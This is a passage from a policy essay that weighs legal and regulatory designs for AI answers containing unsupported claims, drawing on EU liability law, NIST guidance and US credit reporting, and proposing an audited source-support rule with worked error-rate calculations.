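A manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is much narrower than a defence of reasonable care. Everyone in the industry knows that language models write unsupported claims, so a provider could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, even if no checker would have caught the particular claim. Member states can keep existing rules that remove this defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product.

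Courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A compulsory check on health answers could therefore make later lawsuits easier to win, although the provider could rebut the presumption. But a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that results from obeying the law. If a rule forced providers to delete every unsupported sentence, and this removed a correct warning about nuts, the provider could use this defence. A regulator should therefore require providers to deal with unsupported claims but let them choose how.

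### American guidance on citations

The US standards agency NIST comes closest to describing a source check in its Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024. The profile suggests that organisations review and verify the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during ongoing monitoring. The guidance is voluntary and sets no sample size, acceptable error rate or deadline for corrections. A plaintiff could still use it as evidence that a careful provider knew about the precaution.

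### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues want the law to go further than any of these texts. They worry less about blatant inventions than about "careless speech", which is confident and plausible but contains small errors, oversimplifications, misleading references or bias. One such answer may do little harm, but they expect the cumulative effect to damage science, education and public debate.

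EU law already imposes duties of truthfulness in some sectors, such as advertising and journalism. Wachter and colleagues propose a new duty for providers of language models to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to use open, democratic processes to align their models with established facts and draw on more varied and representative sources.

The most serious objection is that somebody would have to decide what is true. A government could abuse the power to fine companies for false answers about a war or a vaccine. Wachter and colleagues themselves note that the European Court of Human Rights declines to settle historical disputes. Open processes would reduce this danger but not remove it. In the United States, such a duty would also face a First Amendment challenge.

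The duty would also be hard to enforce. Wachter and colleagues describe the harms of careless speech as difficult to measure, so an inspector might not be able to tell whether a provider had reduced them. They also accept that technical fixes work only partially, which is a good reason to require effort rather than perfection. The Hangzhou court read China's accuracy rule the same way. In 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, one of the laws Wachter and colleagues had hoped to build on.

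A rule about source support avoids the question of who decides what is true, because the inspector only has to compare an answer with its source. But it would miss much of what worries Wachter and colleagues, because an oversimplified or one-sided answer can have a source for every claim.

### What credit reporting suggests

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates companies that compile files on people's debts and sell reports to lenders. It requires them to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A person who sues under this provision has to show that the procedures were unreasonable, because a wrong report is not in itself a breach. If someone disputes an entry, the company must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or can't be verified.

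That last rule resembles a source-support check, since an entry without support has to go even if nobody has proved it false.

The results are mixed. In a study of 1,001 people that the Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012, 26% found and disputed at least one error in their credit reports that might matter. An agency then changed a report for 21% of the participants. About 5% had an error serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan. These rates are high for a law then four decades old, although nobody has a comparable figure from before 1970. The dispute process corrected many errors, but when the Commission later surveyed 121 participants whose disputes had not gone entirely their way, 84 still believed the reports were wrong.

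One reason may be how the agencies investigated. In 2012 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that they passed about 85% of disputed items to the lender or debt collector that had supplied them, generally without the consumer's documents. The supplier then compared the report with its own records. This catches copying errors but not errors in the supplier's records. A source-support check likewise misses errors in the source, so a dispute process for AI answers should also consider evidence from the complainant.

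A rule on source checks would need inspectors as well as lawsuits to enforce it. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report listed him as a possible match for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit agency, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names, and a jury found that it had not followed reasonable procedures. But in 2021 the Supreme Court allowed only 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the class action to claim damages for this failure, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to any business. People harmed by AI answers would have a similar problem, since they can seldom prove who read those answers.

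The comparison has limits because a credit agency keeps a file on each person, which that person can ask to see. An AI answer may exist only on one user's screen, so the bar maker can't inspect what the assistant has told other people unless the provider keeps records.

### A duty to run a checker

The simplest rule would require providers to run a checker on every answer, or on every answer about listed subjects. An inspector would read the logs to find out which checker ran, what share of answers it checked, what threshold it used, and what happened to the answers that failed.

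A provider could easily meet the wording of the rule without serving its purpose. It could choose a threshold at which almost nothing fails, test only for contradictions, or record the failures and publish the answers anyway. The regulator could test each checker on a secret set of claims and require it to catch a minimum share of the unsupported ones, but a checker that does well on those claims may do badly on the provider's own answers.

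This rule would favour companies that already own good checkers. A small provider could afford the price per answer, but it might have to buy the service from a competitor such as Google. As models improve, a growing share of the flags would be wrong, so the check would become less useful, but the law would still require it.

### A limit on unsupported claims

A regulator could instead limit the share of claims that their sources don't support, for example to 5%, and have an inspector use people to grade a random sample of published answers. Providers could choose how to meet the limit, such as by improving their searches, writing more cautiously or showing only links.

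AI providers could also lower the rate of unsupported claims without helping readers. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and one is unsupported, a rate of 10%. If the model splits each of the nine supported claims into two shorter ones, the rate falls to one in 19, or about 5%. Counting the answers that contain any unsupported claim would prevent this but penalise long answers. An average gives a wrong football score the same weight as a false accusation, so the regulator would need separate limits for sensitive subjects.

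Grading errors could make the limit unfair. If graders mislabel 5% of supported claims and 5% of unsupported claims, a provider that exactly meets the 5% limit will appear to have a rate of 9.5%.

A single limit on the share of unsupported claims favours services that mostly answer easy questions. A specialist medical assistant might fail it while giving better medical answers than a general assistant that passes because many of its questions are about sport and celebrities. As models improve, the regulator would also have to keep lowering the limit and enlarging the sample, because rarer errors are harder to detect. If one claim in 1,000 were unsupported, a sample of 1,000 claims would have a 37% chance of containing none.

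### A duty to recheck after a complaint

Under a rule modelled on credit disputes, a provider would have to compare a disputed answer with its sources and correct any unsupported claim. Grünecker already advises providers to set up procedures for this because, in the Munich court's view, a provider may have to check an answer after a complaint. An inspector would measure how long decisions take, how often an independent reader agrees with them, and how often a corrected claim reappears. The regulator could also submit test complaints about answers whose sources it had already read.

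A provider could technically comply by rejecting complaints automatically, or by deleting one stored answer while its model keeps generating the same claim in other words. In the Munich case, similar claims reappeared after the publishers had complained. The rule should therefore apply to the claim wherever it appears and require the provider to monitor for it afterwards.

This design favours people and companies that monitor their own names. Some will complain about accurate statements they dislike, and a nervous provider may remove them. A source check offers some protection, because the provider can keep a claim that its sources support. The rule does not protect a reader who is made ill by an answer before anyone complains about it.

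This rule should stay useful longer than the others, because better models should lead to fewer justified complaints, and a person can reread a page no matter what technology wrote the answer.

### A safe harbour

A legislature could also protect providers from some lawsuits if they check their answers, publish their error rates and handle complaints properly. The Fair Credit Reporting Act similarly bars many defamation and negligence claims against credit agencies unless they acted with malice or intent to injure, but it lets people sue for breaches of the Act. The EU is more cautious. Following an official technical standard can create a presumption that a high-risk AI system complies with the AI Act, but following a code of practice does not, as a 2026 EU regulation clarified.

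An inspector would compare the provider's written programme with its practice. The main danger is that auditors read the programme but never test the answers, so the provider gets legal protection based on its documents alone. Large companies with compliance departments would benefit most, while people harmed by answers that passed the check would lose their claims. An outdated standard would also protect providers that had fallen behind, so the protection should expire about every two years unless the regulator renews it.

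The protection should cover damages but not court orders to remove a false statement. Otherwise the bar maker could lose the remedy it most wants. A provider should lose the protection for any statement it failed to recheck after a complaint.

### A rule that an inspector could test

The most promising rule would combine the duty to recheck with published error rates. It could have these provisions:

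1. The rule covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and answers based on fetched web pages that concern health, money, or named people and companies.
2. Twice a year, an outside auditor draws 5,000 claims at random for each of these three subjects, 4,000 that the provider's checker passed and 1,000 that it flagged.
3. Two trained people grade each claim without knowing the checker's verdict, first against the cited pages and then against everything the search fetched. A third person settles disagreements. The provider may not use the graded claims to train or adjust its models.
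4. The provider publishes the share of published claims that are unsupported, the checker's miss rate and its false-alarm rate, for each subject and with margins of error.
5. For one year, the provider keeps each answer, the fetched text, the checker's version, score and threshold, and a record of what it did with the answer.
6. After a complaint, a person rereads the answer and its sources within three working days, or one day if it concerns health. The provider corrects or withdraws any unsupported claim, explains its decision, and checks new answers for the same claim for 90 days.

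A provider would break the rule by skipping an audit, publishing figures that an inspector could not reproduce from the logs, or missing a deadline, but not by having a particular error rate. After a few audits, the regulator would know enough to set a sensible limit on error rates, perhaps starting with accusations. Smaller services would have to follow only the sixth provision and keep the records needed to do so.

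The separate samples of passed and flagged claims allow an estimate of the miss rate. Suppose a service produces a million health claims in six months, and its checker flags 150,000 of them and passes 850,000. The graders find that 600 of the 1,000 sampled flags are right and that 120 of the 4,000 sampled passes are unsupported. At these rates, the checker caught about 90,000 unsupported claims and missed about 25,500.

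miss rate = 25,500 / (90,000 + 25,500) = 22%

The check wrongly flags 60,000 of 884,500 supported claims, a false-alarm rate of about 7%. The true miss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 25%, counting only sampling error among the passed claims. That range is narrow enough to show that a provider advertising a 5% miss rate had understated it.

At three minutes per claim and $40 an hour, having two graders check each of the 15,000 claims would cost about $60,000 per audit. Hiring doctors and lawyers as graders would cost more, but the total would still be trivial for a service of this size. Privacy is a more serious problem, because the logs contain questions about health and money. The provider could remove users' identities, but some questions would still reveal who asked them.

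The rule measures only whether sources support the claims in an answer, so it would not catch a missing nut warning or a planted page. But its weakest point is the grading. In the example, the graders found 120 unsupported claims among the 4,000 that the checker had passed. If they wrongly rejected 3% of supported claims, they would find about 120 even if the checker had missed nothing. Trained annotators in the tests by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues made errors far more often than that.

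The auditor could measure this error by mixing in claims that a panel of experts had already settled. That would not help with claims on which careful readers disagree. For those, the result would depend on the graders' instructions, and providers would have a strong incentive to lobby for lenient ones.
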